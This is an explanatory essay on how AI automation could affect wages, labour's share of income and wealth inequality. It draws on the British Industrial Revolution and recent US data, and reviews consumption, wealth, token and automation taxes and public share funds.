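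Some workers gain and others lose well before full automation. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, modelled firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass hard problems up to experts. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable gain most, because they get cheap help without facing a new competitor. If it can also work on its own, the most knowledgeable gain most, because they can direct many AI workers at once. Total output is higher when AI can work on its own, so a government that kept it in an advisory role would give up some output for more equal pay.

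### Paying for a person

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist as good as the best in the world, always available and never tired, and doubts that many patients would insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues reply that compute could hardly replace athletes, because people watch sport to see other people struggle and win. They add that output could keep growing even if machines don't do everything.

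Demand of this kind could keep up labour's share if it were strong enough. Trammell gives the condition in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* A service is human-intrinsic if buyers want a person to provide it, as with a concert. If machines double the supply of everything else, and the price of machine-made goods falls by 60% relative to a concert ticket, people buy twice as much at 40% of the price, so their spending on machine-made goods falls by a fifth relative to concerts. If the price falls by only 30%, that relative spending rises by 40%. The dividing line is a fall of half for each doubling, which is σ = 1 again, with σ now describing consumers' preferences. In the extreme case, everyone who works is a performer of some sort and people spend nearly all their income on one another's services.

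Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects the economy to shift toward what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer is paying for, much as 40% of the American workforce once moved off farms and into factories and offices. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points to the many jobs that people still do even though employers could have automated them long ago.

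Those jobs show that the demand exists, but not that it will grow faster than demand for everything else. Inventors keep finding new things for machines to make, so a rich person who has enough cars may still want a spaceship. Even if labour's share of income held up, most of it might go to a few stars, because a billion fans can watch the same footballer.

Societies can also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call priests, judges and lawmakers possible "nostalgic jobs", and find that wages can keep growing under full automation if there are enough of these jobs. They also consider a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, it would start doing so around year 14. The country gives up little output at first, but eventually almost all the output it could have had. Such a policy would be hard to sustain if a rival had not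 adopted it, and reserving judges' jobs for people would be harder to justify if AI judges turned out to be fairer.

### Land and energy

Restrepo's floor under wages depends on the assumption that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Thompson and colleagues doubt that assumption, because rare earth minerals and other materials could run short even if compute were abundant. A worker who moved to the zone without AI would also need farmland and fuel, and would have to outbid data centres for both.

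Suppose land and other resources that nobody can make more of account for 10% of income, and digital workers and machinery both multiply a thousandfold. Each worker then has a thousandth as much land, and in the standard formula with σ at 1, the wage falls by half. Technology would have to double productivity just to keep wages where they were. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource of this size to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years instead of rising forever. By year 25 people had lost their scarcity value, even though there were still tasks only they could do.

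Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, goes further and puts the chance of wages falling too low to live on at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. In the short run, he worries that digital workers will multiply faster than the things they work with. Doubling the American railway network would be a huge project, whereas the world's compute doubles every few years. In the long run, he thinks technological progress will slow too much to keep wages up. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional digital worker makes land and energy scarcer. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because starvation shrank the workforce, which pushed pay back up. Digital workers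 need only electricity, so wages could settle at the cost of that electricity, even if people can't live on it.

Barnett's probabilities are guesses, and his two arguments deserve different weight. The long-run argument is hard to fault if you accept its assumptions, but it may concern a time thousands of years away. The 20-year figure depends on the number of digital workers growing faster than both construction and invention, and he thinks faster invention could keep wages up for many years. Restrepo adds that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

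If wages fell below subsistence, people could still live on dividends, government payments or charity. Restrepo calculates that even if land stayed scarce, wages and rents together would be higher than before, without counting the income from compute. A family that owned a farm could live well on that, but not one with only its work to sell.

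## Workers' share of income, from the Industrial Revolution to 2026

No country has reached full automation, so the historical evidence comes from periods when machines took over only some of the work. In Britain, as steam engines and spinning machines spread between 1780 and 1840, output per worker grew by 46%, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) grew by only 12%. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' pause* (2009), named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers.

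Workers fared worst from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker rose by about a fifth and the average real wage didn't rise. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half by the middle of the 19th. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%, partly at the expense of landowners, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%.

After 1840, wages grew faster than output. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, and by 1900 labour's share of income was back to about 60%. From 1780 to 1900, output per worker grew 2.8-fold and real wages 2.5-fold, so workers eventually got most of the gain. But an average worker who started work in 1800 could have gone 30 years without a real pay rise.

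### Why British wages caught up

In Allen's account, the new technology acted much like a sudden increase in the number of workers. Britain had too few of the mills, houses and railways that this extra labour needed. Labour was a poor substitute for capital (the elasticity of substitution was only about 0.2), so owners of capital could charge a great deal for it.

Capitalists' high profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landlords about 14% of their rents. As income shifted toward capitalists, investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise along with productivity.

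Allen tested this account by changing one thing at a time in a model of the economy. Without faster technical progress, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. Without population growth, wages kept up with output fairly well, because the country had fewer new workers to equip. But Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population growth can't have caused the pause by itself.

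Other historians blame bad luck. Poor harvests and the wars against Napoleon made food expensive, the Corn Laws kept out cheap foreign grain until 1846, and American wheat brought prices down after 1870. Allen's model leaves all of this out, and he fitted it to the division of income in only two years, 1770 and 1860, but it still gets the timing about right. He accepts that cheap grain and emigration helped wages, but thinks they mattered less than investment.

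The historian Gregory Clark disputes that the pause happened. His price index gives faster growth in real wages and his estimates of national income give slower growth in output, which together would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen replies that an index combining the best parts of Clark's and the older one is much closer to the older one. Even Clark's wage figures show a pause, though a milder one. Allen also thinks Clark overstates incomes in 1801, and so understates later growth, because he relied on rents from new leases, which exceed average rents when prices are rising. The pause therefore looks real, but its size is less certain.

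### The American record

The description of an Engels' pause also roughly fits recent decades in the United States, according to Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019). Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr put labour's share at 60% to 65% after the Second World War (*Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, 2026). The share began falling in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic and dropped especially steeply in the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it reached 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026).

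Another official figure, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, was lower still. In the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the economy. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

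The two figures cover different people and different parts of the economy. The 52.8% covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of American output. It includes an estimate for the self-employed, who are assumed to earn as much per hour as employees, according to the technical notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026). The 49.6% covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay as labour income, so a self-employed plumber's earnings add to total income but not to labour's part of it. It also covers housing, where national accountants treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves and count all of that rent as capital income.

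Some published figures are much higher. The accounting firm KPMG calculated that employees received 61.9% of GDP, down from 66.6% in 1982 (Fortune, 2026). That can't be right if employees receive about half of gross domestic income, which in theory equals GDP. KPMG probably divided by national income, which is smaller because it leaves out the wear and tear on buildings and machines. Comparisons of labour shares over time therefore need to use a single series.

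### How much of the fall is real

Taxes can lower labour's measured share of income even when workers and owners split their income as before. Suppose businesses pay workers $55, owners $40, and the government $5 in sales taxes and customs duties. Labour's measured share is 55% of the $100 total. If duties rise by $2 and prices rise to cover them, pay and profits stay the same, but the total rises to $102 and labour's share falls to 53.9%.

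The United States has recently raised a lot of money from customs duties. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, excluded such taxes from total income. On his measure, labour's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and then stopped falling, at least up to the first quarter of 2026. His correction still shows the long decline, but it may remove most of the recent plunge.

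Part of the long decline also depends on whether income is labelled as wages or profit. A dentist who owns her practice might once have paid herself a salary of $300,000. Changes in tax law gave many such owners a reason to take part of that money as business profit instead, for the same work. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this shift explains about a third of the fall in corporations' labour share since 2000.

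Capital owners have not gained all of the income share that workers lost. The economist Scott Sumner, in a comment reposted by Free Market Alternative (2026), notes that depreciation and indirect taxes have taken a growing part of gross domestic income. He adds that much of the rise in capital income has been imputed rent, which is the rent homeowners are counted as paying themselves. Imputed rent matters for the 49.6% figure, but it can't explain the fall to 52.8%, because that series excludes owner-occupied homes.

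One percentage point of national income is about $300 billion a year, or nearly $2,000 per worker, according to Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over*, so a five-point fall in labour's share would cost the average worker nearly $10,000 a year. This holds only if output would have grown just as much with a stable labour share. If the machines that lowered the share also raised output, workers lost less and may have gained.

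### Robots, superstar firms and unions

Before he modelled full automation, Restrepo studied industrial robots with the economist Daron Acemoglu. Their *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared American local areas from 1990 to 2007. Areas that already specialised in industries such as car making were bound to get more robots than others, so differences in how jobs and pay changed could reveal the robots' effect. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

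The country as a whole added roughly one robot per thousand workers in that period. Total pay would then have fallen by about 0.7%, or less than half a percentage point of national income if output stayed the same. Robots alone explain little of the decline. But they are only one kind of automation, and office software has replaced far more kinds of work.

Labour's share of income can also fall without any company reducing the share it pays its workers. Suppose one firm pays 70% of its income to workers and a rival with the same income pays 50%, for an average of 60%. If the rival grows until it earns three-quarters of the two firms' income, the average falls to 55%. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues found that most of the decline in the American industries they studied came from sales moving to highly productive firms that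 spend relatively little of their income on labour. The share fell most in industries where a few firms' share of sales had grown most.

Growing firms may also have raised their prices relative to their costs. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) that American listed companies charged on average 21% more than the cost of producing one more unit in 1980, and 61% more in 2016. If nothing else had changed, that increase would have cut labour's share by a quarter, from 65% to about 49%, far more than it fell in those years. Some of the extra margin must have paid for costs that this measure leaves out, such as research, marketing and head-office salaries.

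Economists still disagree about whether superstar firms grew because competition weakened or because it got tougher. Tougher competition could have this effect because shoppers who can easily compare prices online will move to the most efficient seller, which then grows even if it charges less than its rivals.

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers put more weight on workers' lost bargaining power in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020). They argue that unions once won employees part of their companies' profits, which shareholders now keep. Bernstein's observation that the labour share has been falling while unemployment is low fits this well, since workers used to win a larger share when employers were short of staff.

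The timing fits less well, because union membership fell from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to about 13% in 2000, yet labour's share stayed near its old range until 2001. Weaker unions should also have lowered labour's share inside the typical firm, but Autor and colleagues found that most of the change came from some firms outgrowing others. The share has fallen in other countries too, according to a review by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis quoted in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (Jayakumar, 2026), so American tax law and unions can't be the whole explanation. Superstar firms look like the best-supported part of the explanation, but the causes overlap, since a firm may become a superstar by automating, and nobody has separated them cleanly.

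### How much is due to AI

Most of the decline happened before AI could do much paid work. Karabarbounis found that in 2022 the American labour share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, and ChatGPT was not released until that November. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains behind record profits also largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, tighter cost control and capital spending.

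The steep drop of the past year doesn't look like the work of AI either. Bernstein gives a simple rule for it:

change in labour's share ≈ growth in hourly pay − inflation − growth in productivity

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in American businesses rose by 3.6%, the prices of what they produced by 4.7% and productivity by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Labour's share therefore fell by about 3.2%, or 1.7 percentage points. Productivity grew no faster than its average since 1947, but inflation had risen. If prices had risen by 2.4%, as they did in 2025, and pay by the same 3.6%, the share would have fallen by only 0.9%. Roytburg blames oil for much of the year's inflation, and higher customs duties will have added to it.

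Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, thinks AI is pushing income away from workers by changing what companies invest in. Money that goes into a data centre can't also pay for houses or factories, and a data centre employs very few people for its cost. As investment moves into AI, demand for labour is therefore lower than it would otherwise be. He expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

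This could happen even if AI never did anyone's job well, and it would stop if companies stopped building. Krugman agrees with Daco that labour's share was falling long before AI. They differ mainly in emphasis, since Daco explains the gains companies have already made while Krugman predicts where the investment boom will lead. The evidence on Krugman's prediction is mixed. Roytburg cites a manager in Chicago who said that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres, which suggests that the boom is supporting some workers now. But American net imports of large computers have risen from about $50 billion a year to an annual rate of $450 billion, and building those computers employs people abroad.

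If AI were replacing people, the effect should appear first in the jobs it does best, such as answering customers' questions. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI system that suggested replies helped them solve 14% more problems an hour. The newest agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced hardly improved. A call centre with a fixed number of calls would then need about 12% fewer agents, though one that cut its prices might attract enough new business to keep them all.

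The evidence on young workers is more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records of millions of American workers. In its first version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including customer service and programming, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay barely changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners. Technology companies were also cutting back after a pandemic hiring spree. The comparison allows for changes that affected a whole firm, but a firm that cut back because it had hired too many young programmers would still look like one replacing them with AI.

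These losses are too small to change the national figures much, because beginners earn only a small part of total pay. Barr said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and had made some workers more productive, according to IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026).

### What past machines can tell us about full automation

The British record shows that workers can wait half a century to share in the gains from a technological boom, even as their country grows much richer. It is much weaker evidence that they will eventually share in them. British wages recovered because new mills and railways needed people to run them, so investment made workers scarce. Under full automation, owners could invest their profits in more digital workers, and investment would no longer make human workers scarce.

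The decline in labour's share of American income is also a poor forecast. The share has fallen by about 12 percentage points in 25 years, and at that pace it would take more than a century to reach zero. But the pace reflects how quickly companies automated with earlier machines, which always left people plenty to do. A long run of rising wages would not rule out the kind of collapse that Korinek and Suh describe, either.

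The evidence that AI was reducing labour's share of income would be stronger if the share kept falling after customs duties and other indirect taxes were removed from the calculation, while productivity grew much faster than its usual 2% a year. Prakken's corrected series showed no such fall in labour's share up to early 2026. Pay would also fall in jobs exposed to AI, and people who left those jobs would struggle to find others that paid as well.

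## Who owns the capital and what taxes could change

A falling labour share makes incomes less equal only if some people own much more capital than others. Suppose ten households earn the same wages and one of them also owns all the capital. When capital's share of income is 40%, that household receives all of that 40% plus a tenth of the 60% paid in wages, or 46% of total income. When capital's share is 90%, the household receives 91%. If all ten owned equal amounts of capital, each would receive a tenth of total income in both cases.

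The United States is closer to the first case. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of households owned 54% of the public company shares that households held, and the next 9% owned another 39%, according to Trammell and Patel. The poorer half owned 1%.

Economists often describe such a distribution with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Doubling it gives the average gap between two randomly chosen people, as a fraction of the mean. Trammell and Patel give US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Two random Americans' incomes therefore differ on average by 84% of mean income, and their wealth by 150% of mean wealth.

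If capital earned nearly all income and every kind of capital paid the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But some kinds of capital would probably gain more than others. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, which aren't used to build or run digital workers. Trammell and Patel expect company shares to gain much more, which would push the Gini coefficient above 0.75. They doubt that the land under those homes would gain enough to make up the difference any time soon, because land is still cheap in parts of the country. The price of a typical American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

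### Why large fortunes could keep pulling ahead

In the past, saving by the rich pushed down their own returns because, as with the workshop's hammers, capital earns less as more of it accumulates. Trammell and Patel compare the rich to oasis owners who keep digging wells until the desert is a swamp. Water is then nearly worthless, and the people who drink it get the benefit. Digital workers and robots need nobody to operate them, so owners could keep adding more without the return falling so far.

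Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two households each own $100,000, and their only income is a 10% annual return on it. One saves 80% of its income and the other 40%, so their wealth grows by 8% and 4% a year. After 18 years the first has about $400,000 and the second about $200,000. Both keep getting richer, but the ratio between them doubles about every 18 years, so after 54 years the first has nearly eight times as much as the second.

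Rich households also tend to earn higher returns. If the thriftier household earned 12%, the ratio would double about every 13 years. Large investors can pay for better advice and can buy into young companies before the public can. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value, and they expect the trend to continue. They concede that AI could reverse it by making such firms easier to value or making it cheaper to pool small savers' money.

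Today, a founder who starts with little can become richer than an heir. If AI systems founded the companies, investors would own them from the start, and people could no longer get rich this way. Most people also save from their wages, so a generation without wages would depend on what its parents passed on. An heir who squandered a fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that limit how fast their descendants can spend.

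They suggest that if everyone saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, income inequality would level off at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. If some people always saved more than others, the coefficient would keep rising toward 1. These predictions are less certain than the initial jump, which requires only that income move from wages to capital, because the later rise requires some families to keep saving more than others for generations.

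### What the formal models add

Automation may already have widened the gap between fortunes. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, built a model in which it does so by raising the return on wealth. In textbook models, a higher return attracts more saving until the return falls back to where it began. Moll and colleagues assume instead that every fortune has some chance each year of vanishing, which leaves its owner with only a wage. The long-run return is then

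return = ρ + p × θ × (capital's share of income after depreciation)

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, p is the yearly chance of losing everything, and θ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time. Automation raises capital's share and therefore the return, so fortunes grow faster while they last. Because owners receive some of the productivity gain as a higher return, wages are also more likely to stagnate.

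The basic model produces far less inequality at the top than the United States has, so Moll and colleagues added risky investments that make some investors rich quickly. They then automated routine jobs in the model until labour's share had fallen as much as it really did after 1980. Their index of inequality among top incomes rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75% of the rise that other economists had estimated from American data. This means that the income needed to enter the top 0.1% rose from about 3.5 times the income needed to enter the top 1% to about 4.5 times.

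The 75% is probably too high, because the calculation attributes the whole fall in labour's share to automation, including the part due to tax law and the growth of superstar firms. Interest rates on government bonds also fell over these decades, which seems to contradict a model of rising returns. Moll and colleagues reply that rich investors hold mostly riskier assets, and estimate that the return on investors' whole portfolios rose between 1980 and 2007.

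People might also start competing for wealth before full automation arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that digital workers will one day take over all human work, and that households will control them in proportion to their wealth on that day. In the model, everyone saves more to gain a larger share, so no one's share grows and everyone has consumed less. One-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

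That model probably exaggerates the contest, because it fixes the total number of digital workers, so one household's gain is another's loss. In reality, companies could make more copies. The model also gives every household the same forecast of when AI will arrive, though Maresca acknowledges that most people probably don't expect it to. If only some households saw it coming and could afford to save for it, other households' saving would not cancel out theirs, and they would end up with more of the digital workers.

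### How much inequality matters

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts Trammell and Patel's arithmetic but thinks their scenario assumes too much, above all that people rather than AI systems would still own the capital. He also asks why, even if people did own it, it should matter that someone owns a galaxy when everyone else lives far better than today. In such a rich world, a small tax would raise a lot of money. In the earlier example of 100 people and 9,900 units of machine compute, capital earns $495 million a year. A 1% tax on that would give each person nearly $50,000, about as much as their wage.

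This is a good answer to the fear of mass poverty, as long as governments still choose to collect the tax. But it doesn't address the fear that owners of vast fortunes would buy political power, which Mowshowitz himself considers a sound reason to worry about inequality.

The economist Tom Holden objected that what people consume matters more than what they own. An owner who reinvests all her income lives no better for it, and taxing her capital means less investment. Trammell has since added a note to the essay accepting that a consumption tax could also even out after-tax incomes, though it would leave capital in few hands.

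Rich people might also run out of things they want from machines. In an interview with Patel, Trammell argued that some people never would, perhaps because they want to explore the universe. Those people would save the most, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth and their preferences would determine what the economy made. Imas responded that if people had enough capital, returns would fall and the rich would save less and spend more. Trammell's argument works if the people who always want more, or heirs who share their tastes, keep control of the money for long enough.

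### Taxing what people spend

New taxes have often followed big changes in the economy. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives the examples of the modern income tax in the early 20th century and value added tax in the late 20th. Digital workers could make another new tax necessary, because governments in rich countries get most of their money from taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such taxes can raise:

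maximum revenue / output = L / (1 + εL)

Here L is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, taxes on work can raise at most 46% of output when L is 60%, and under 10% when L is 10%. American governments now raise about 25% of output from all taxes. If labour's share fell below about 29%, no tax rate on work could raise that much.

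Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax, such as a value-added tax. A constant 50% tax on spending has the same effect as a one-third tax on wages plus a one-off one-third tax on existing wealth. The spending tax does not discourage saving, because it leaves the return to saving unchanged. At a 10% return, someone with $100 can buy $66.67 of goods today or $73.33 next year, which is still 10% more. If the government instead took half of all investment income, they could buy $100 of goods today or $105 next year, halving the return to saving.

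Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace every existing American tax. Governments could set the rate much higher if few people worked for money, because the tax would then discourage little work. In their simplest model without labour, a high enough consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, makes everyone's consumption almost equal. In practice, people would evade such a tax or make more things at home, and home production would be easy for anyone with a capable robot. Once evasion limited the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on ordinary returns to capital, even though it discourages saving.

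A consumption tax also applies to a fortune only when somebody spends it. An owner worth $100 billion who buys $100 million of goods a year would pay $50 million at a 50% rate, or 0.05% of the fortune. Trammell and Patel conclude that ownership of capital would still eventually concentrate completely under a flat consumption tax whose revenue is shared out equally.

Korinek and Lockwood would have governments switch to an annual tax on capital itself if a few owners had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest, or if AI systems used most output for purposes of their own. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Capital that would otherwise grow by 20% a year would still grow by about 15%, and so would the payments to people. With a different but plausible assumption about how willing people are to wait,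 the best rate is about 11%. People would receive more at first, but their payments would grow by only about 7% a year.

### Taxing fortunes

A progressive wealth tax could stop one fortune from outgrowing another. In the example of the two households, the thriftier one would stop pulling ahead if it alone paid 5% of its wealth each year, which is half its income, and still saved 80% of its remaining income. The tax would also slow growth, because it falls on the people who save most. Trammell and Patel think it would slow growth more than it would today, since investment alone would drive growth, but they still favour the tax because it keeps ownership of capital widely spread.

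Krugman writes that American wealth is already far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late 19th century, and that effective taxes on capital are low. A wealth tax requires valuing everything people own each year, which is easy for listed shares but hard for a private AI company. The company's founder might also have to sell part of it to pay the tax. Mowshowitz thinks most rich people put up with high income taxes if a place offers them enough, but that wealth taxes make them leave and take their capital with them.

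Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn. About half of what people leave behind is money they did not live long enough to spend, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving. But an inheritance tax raises nothing from owners who don't die, and Mowshowitz expects medicine in such a world to have cured ageing.

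They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American law already requires of charitable foundations. Mowshowitz thinks this would cause enormous waste. Owners could also avoid the requirement by counting research or other investments as spending.

Moving capital abroad is a bigger problem for all these taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. If she reinvests everything at a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At a 100% return, it takes about seven months. Wear and obsolescence speed this up. The chips that run AI lose about 30% of their value each year, so if she stopped replacing them, they would lose about half their value in two years.

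Fully automated factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, so they could move more easily to countries with low taxes. Trammell and Patel therefore think countries would have to agree on a common tax on capital. There is some precedent for forcing tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A tax haven full of digital workers might be harder to pressure if its economy had outgrown those of the countries threatening it.

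Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so even a tax that took all of that income wouldn't reach most capital income. Consumption taxes are also hard to avoid by moving capital, because governments collect them where the buyer lives.

### Taxing AI itself

Korinek and Lockwood sort proposed AI taxes by who ends up paying. A yearly tax on chips or robots is a tax on capital, so it discourages companies from buying them. A tax on an AI tutor or a robot cleaner that a family hires is a consumption tax. They would start with consumption taxes and save capital taxes for an economy in which little output reaches human consumers.

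In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a 10% rate, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would pay the government 10 cents. The cloud company running the model would check the token count and report the tax. If it couldn't verify the count, it would apply a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model.

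The tax's main attraction is that countries could collect it where people use AI, so a country that hosts no AI company could still tax its own residents' tokens. Under ordinary corporate taxes, a multinational can transfer its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and record the profits there. Irwin and colleagues don't yet have a solution for people who run a model on their own computers, which anyone can do with an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are free to download).

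They would also exempt business customers, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, because taxing what companies use in production makes production less efficient. But an insurer that replaced 100 clerks with digital workers would pay no token tax on them. The tax could raise money from consumers but would do little to protect jobs, which is the purpose of many of the robot taxes that Irwin and colleagues start from.

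Taxing job losses directly would do more to protect jobs. According to London Futurists, *The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper by Brett Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, recommends taxing automation that eliminates jobs, much as a pollution tax charges a factory for the harm it causes. A new company could avoid such a tax by using digital workers from the start instead of hiring people. Irwin and colleagues rate such taxes as hard to audit.

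### Compensating the people who lose

When AI raises total output, the winners could in principle pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out how heavy the taxes would have to be. In their model, some workers compete with AI while others build it and also work alongside it. (A third group, such as nurses, does neither, and its pay rises in line with output.)

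The table applies their equations to a simple case with equal numbers of builders and competing workers, who all earn $50,000 when companies first adopt AI. Only builders can make AI.

| Productivity of AI | Competing workers' wage | Builders' wage | Tax on builders that restores the $50,000 | Tax on builders that makes pay equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first adoption) | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
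| 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | $12,500 | $200,000 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | $5,000 | $500,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

If the government only wants to restore the old wage, the tax rate rises and then falls, because the builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the tax they owe. If it wants everyone to share equally in the gains, the rate keeps rising. Compensating people may therefore be hardest fairly early, when many have lost income and the economy is not yet much richer.

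Retraining doesn't close the wage gap in this model. While companies are still adopting AI, the ratio between the two wages depends only on how productive AI is. Competing workers who became builders would earn the higher wage, but those who didn't would be as far behind as before.

A government might prefer to tax AI companies' profits. In the model, competitive companies earn none, but a monopolist profits by pricing above cost. Jackson and Kanik find that at first these profits are too small to compensate the workers who compete with AI. Profit is the margin on each sale times the number of sales, and both start near zero, whereas the lower price of AI cuts these workers' pay immediately. Later the profits grow large enough that taxing them alone could restore the old wage. Even then, the builders would be better off after tax if the monopolist were forced to charge a competitive price,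 because a monopolist holds back output.

Real profits also include a reward for risk. Suppose a fund invests $1 million in each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth returns $11 million, so the fund has made 10% overall. A tax of half the successful company's $10 million gain would turn that into a 40% loss, unless the government also refunded half the fund's losses on the other nine. Korinek and Lockwood see little harm in taxing profits above the level that made the investment worthwhile, but they accept that such profits are hard to identify.

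Jackson and Kanik's result is also too optimistic in some ways. Everyone in their model works the same hours whatever the tax, so taxing wages doesn't reduce output. The model also assumes that AI is made entirely by workers, so most of the gains go to engineers, whose pay is easy to tax. In reality, much of the money goes to owners of chips and companies. The government would also have to know who lost in order to compensate them. In the interview, Patel asked whether AI could put people out of work without creating enough wealth to compensate them, especially as officials would struggle to identify who had been replaced. Trammell thought this could happen, for instance if AI cost only slightly less than the workers it replaced. But he considered it unlikely, because AI good enough to automate so many jobs would probably make the economy grow very fast.

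### Giving people shares

Governments could also spread ownership of capital directly. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving 50% of the largest AI companies' stock into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend, according to The New Republic. If those companies paid out $100 billion a year, the fund's half would give each American about $150 a year. If they reinvested all their earnings instead, the fund would pay nothing, though its shares could become more valuable.

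Taking half the stock is a one-off tax on existing wealth. It can't discourage investments already made, but it would discourage new ones if investors expected the government to do it again. In the interview, Trammell preferred that the government buy the shares with money from a broad tax, perhaps on consumption. This would compensate the current owners and spread the cost beyond companies that happened to be famous.

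A fund could start buying shares now, while most people still have wages. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance. If AI takes over most work, the shares should pay well just when people need the money. If it doesn't, the shares may do badly, but people will still have their jobs. They also mention windfall clauses, in which a company promises to share exceptionally high profits. These clauses are voluntary, so they bind only the companies that sign them.

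The fund could keep the shares and pay dividends, or it could give the shares to individuals, a policy often called universal basic capital. Imas worries that people who live on a government payment depend on whoever is in office, while shareholders have property of their own. But he points out that new shares won't help someone much if she loses her job six months after receiving them. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, could start paying at once. People might also sell their shares and spend the money, leaving themselves and their children with nothing to live on. Trammell and Patel suggest that limiting how fast people can spend their capital might be necessary if there were no other redistribution.

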